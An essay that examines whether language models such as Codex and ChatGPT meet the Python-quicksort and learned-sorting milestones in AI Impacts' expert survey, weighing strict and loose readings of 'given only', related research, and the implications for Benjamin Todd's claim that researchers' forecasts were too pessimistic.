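Neither side disputes that ChatGPT can write a quicksort on request. They disagree about what the system is allowed to have seen beforehand. For the Python milestone, AI Impacts told respondents to suppose that the system "is given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Language models learn to program from huge amounts of public code, which includes many quicksorts.

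### Two readings of "given only"

On the strict reading, "given only" covers everything the system learns from, including its training. A model trained on published quicksorts has been given far more than the two permitted items, so it doesn't meet the milestone, however good its code is. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts took this view, according to the forum comment attributed to Alexander. Stein-Perlman then confirmed that he didn't think large language models should count for the "sorting milestones".

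On the loose reading, the phrase applies only to the request. Levermore preferred this reading, under which Codex, a language model for code that OpenAI announced in 2021, meets the milestone. He argued that AI Impacts would have written "trained only on" if it had meant to restrict training. He also cited the StarCraft milestone, beating the best human players "given a video of the screen", which limits what the program sees during a match but doesn't restrict its training. Levermore was unsure and open to persuasion.

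Other milestones in the survey give some support to each side. The Go milestone uses the words "training only on", so AI Impacts could have used them in the Python question too if it meant to restrict training. But the closest match to the Python wording is a task about translating speech in a new language "given only" subtitled films. AI Impacts adds that the system may also have training data for other languages, which it would have had little reason to say if "given only" left training unrestricted. Two more milestones explicitly let the system train on other games or on pictures of other objects, while the Python question includes no such permission.

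The sorting milestone, immediately before Python in the questionnaire, is stronger evidence. The system must learn to sort "without being given the form of the solution". In a note, AI Impacts explains that one earlier type of network learned a lot about that form by training on stack traces (step-by-step records of a program running), so in that question, at least, "given" includes training.

The questions' history supports the same reading. Grace and colleagues used the same wording in 2016, after developing the questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. The sorting question cites three papers from 2015, all about networks that learn a procedure from examples. The Python question seems to be the next step, in which a system works out quicksort by watching it and then writes it as code.

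So the strict reading fits the wording better, but it can't be taken entirely literally. A system that had seen only a definition and a few lists wouldn't know any Python, let alone how to write code that humans can read. A workable version would let the system learn Python and general programming but keep sorting algorithms out of its training. AI Impacts never specified this, so respondents had to decide what to allow.

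### A worked example

Quicksort picks one number as the "pivot", moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, then does the same to each side. If the pivot is always the first number, a short trace looks like this:

```
5 2 8 1 6
(2 1) 5 (8 6)     pivot 5
1 2 5 (8 6)       pivot 2
1 2 5 6 8         pivot 8
```

A tester would show the system several traces like this one. The request might say that a sorted list contains the same numbers as the original, with no number coming before a smaller one, and ask for a short, clear Python function that sorts any list in the way shown. It should leave out the word "quicksort", which would give the answer away. A good reply would be:

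```python
def sort(items):
    if len(items) < 2:
        return items
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x >= pivot]
    return sort(smaller) + [pivot] + sort(larger)
```

On the loose reading, the tester runs this function on some new lists, checks that it is readable and reasonably fast, and counts the milestone as met. On the strict reading, the same reply from Codex or ChatGPT shows very little, because many tutorials contain almost identical functions and the model may have recognised the trace and recalled the code.

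The tester could make recall harder by inventing a new sorting procedure, since the milestone covers "simple algorithms like quicksort", not just quicksort. The function would then have to follow the same intermediate steps as that procedure. Even so, a model trained on dozens of sorting algorithms would have a large advantage.

### What a strict test would need

The cleanest test would be to train a new model on text and code with every sorting algorithm removed, including textbook explanations and versions in other programming languages. Zhao, Luo and colleagues say in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) that this retraining would cost too much. They instead trained existing models to stop outputting what they had learned about a particular algorithm, then gave them a programming problem that called for it.

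They did this for 20 classic algorithms, though not quicksort, with three fairly small models. Without hints, the models between them recovered only 11 of the 20, despite 128 attempts per algorithm. With a step-by-step description of the method, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once. The Python milestone falls somewhere between these conditions, because a quicksort trace reveals much of the method without explaining it.

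This isn't quite the strict test, because a model may keep traces of what it has "forgotten", and it still knows related algorithms. But Zhao and colleagues also found that merely stopping models from writing an algorithm's name sharply reduced their success rates. The models evidently rely heavily on recall, which is a good reason to take Stein-Perlman's objection seriously.

Another experiment tested models trained without any code. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a language model trained only on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe testing such "vintage" models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that, according to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), OpenAI introduced alongside Codex. They first showed the models a few randomly chosen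 Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem. Given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, one model correctly wrote the function that decodes it.

No one can claim that the answer was in this model's training data. But the model only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, which is much easier than working out quicksort.

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, also learned without human code to copy. It used reinforcement learning, building programs one processor instruction at a time and receiving rewards for sorting correctly and quickly. Some of its routines were faster than the human-written ones in a standard C++ library, which then adopted them. Unlike Codex, which had seen existing sorting code in training, AlphaDev comes close to meeting the strict condition on what the system may learn from. However, it wrote low-level assembly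 code rather than the readable Python that Codex could write, and its fixed-length routines sort only three to five items.

### Learning to sort

The sorting milestone requires a system to learn to efficiently sort lists "much larger than in any training set used", and doesn't involve writing code.

This is different from writing a sorting program. The seven-line function above works on a list of any length because it repeats the same rule as often as necessary. A neural network trained on short lists may learn a method that only works at those lengths. The milestone tests whether the network itself has learned a general rule, which a chatbot doesn't demonstrate by writing a program or running Python's built-in sort.

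That is a problem for Alexander, who almost certainly credits sorting to ChatGPT. ChatGPT couldn't run code when it came out, so it could only write a program or sort the numbers itself. Either way, it had trained on plenty of sorting code. AI Impacts treats stack traces as revealing "a lot of information about the form of the solution", and finished code reveals all of it. So Stein-Perlman's objection to language models is even stronger here than for Python.

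Levermore also marked the milestone as met, but he relied on a system that isn't a language model. Kristo, Vaidya and colleagues (2020), in *The Case for a Learned Sorting Algorithm*, describe a program that first looks at a small sample of the list. From the sample it fits a model, $F(x)$, which estimates the fraction of numbers in the list that are no larger than $x$. In a list of $N$ numbers, the place of $x$ should then be roughly

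$$\text{position}(x) \approx F(x) \times N.$$

If the model estimates that 30% of a million numbers are no larger than 7.2, the program puts 7.2 near position 300,000. It does this in stages, moving numbers into smaller and smaller buckets, and finishes with a conventional sort to correct small mistakes. On lists of up to a billion numbers, the program was on average 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ sort.

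The model learns only how the numbers are spread out, from a sample much smaller than the billion numbers the program sorts. People wrote the procedure that sorts them, including the step that guarantees a correct result, so the system had the form of the solution from the start. The program also slows down when a list has many repeated values, as Kristo, Vaidya and Kraska (2021) acknowledge.

Stein-Perlman read a draft of Levermore's grading and deferred to him on this milestone. Levermore said that nobody had tried to find flaws in his reasoning. "Not met" seems the better verdict based on the milestone's wording.

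### Closer attempts at sorting

Better candidates come from the line of research that the question cites. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on lists of up to 20 numbers, and it could sort lists of up to 60. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) taught a network a version of quicksort that calls itself on smaller lists, and it sorted every list they tried. Without this recursion, the network started making mistakes at 11 numbers. Both systems learned by imitating a known algorithm step by step, which is the help that AI Impacts ruled out.

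Li, Gimeno and colleagues came closest in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020). Their first network took the whole list as input at every step. It trained on lists of 10 to 20 numbers and sorted those perfectly, but failed on every list of 40 or more. They then gave a network only comparisons between a few numbers at a time, along with simple instructions such as swapping two numbers or calling a function. This network was trained to imitate quicksort on lists of 30 to 50 numbers, and it sorted lists of 10,000 without an error. It needed about 8% fewer steps than quicksort.

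Li and colleagues also trained a version with no teacher. It sorted correctly, but took about 502,000 steps for 1,000 numbers, compared with about 26,000 for the version that had learned from quicksort. So in 2020 a network could learn to sort much longer lists, but it did so efficiently only if it had the solution to imitate. The milestone requires efficient sorting without being shown the solution. They had also designed the instructions so that quicksort was possible, which is a further hint about the answer.

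Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, often struggle with inputs longer than those in their training. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues got small transformers to sort lists somewhat longer than those they had trained on, but the milestone requires sorting "much larger" lists.

As with Angry Birds, the task may have been feasible in 2022 without any lab attempting it, since ordinary sorting programs already work well. But the evidence doesn't support Alexander's verdict, and without sorting he has four ChatGPT milestones instead of five.

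### What this does to Todd's argument

The Python dispute matters because people use the forecast to argue that AI researchers underestimate the pace of progress. Benjamin Todd does so in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (March 2025), which became the 80,000 Hours review of expert forecasts. He writes that researchers' estimates have historically been "too pessimistic", and the only forecast he cites for an individual task is the Python one. He describes the task as writing "simple Python code" and thinks AI could "maybe" do it in 2023 and "definitely by 2024".

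If training on existing code counts, Todd is too generous to the researchers, because Codex came out a year before the survey. By 2026 tasks like this were routine even for small models. The two models in Zhao and colleagues' study that reason before answering have only 4 and 12 billion parameters, but both could solve almost all of the 20 algorithm problems before they were made to forget anything.

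On the strict reading, the example doesn't show that the researchers were too pessimistic, because nobody has published the required test and there is no date to compare with the forecast. A leading lab could probably pass it by now, given how well small models do with step-by-step descriptions, but that is a guess and isn't much evidence of what was feasible in 2022.

The researchers' answers suggest that many read the question strictly. GitHub put Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, on general sale in June 2022, while the survey was open. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast for Python was still 2025. It is hard to believe that most machine-learning researchers thought in late 2023 that AI couldn't write a quicksort on request. Habit may explain some of the answers, but other respondents were probably forecasting a harder task than the one Todd describes.

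The milestone on questions without a definite answer would be a better example for Todd, because its wording doesn't restrict what the system may learn from.
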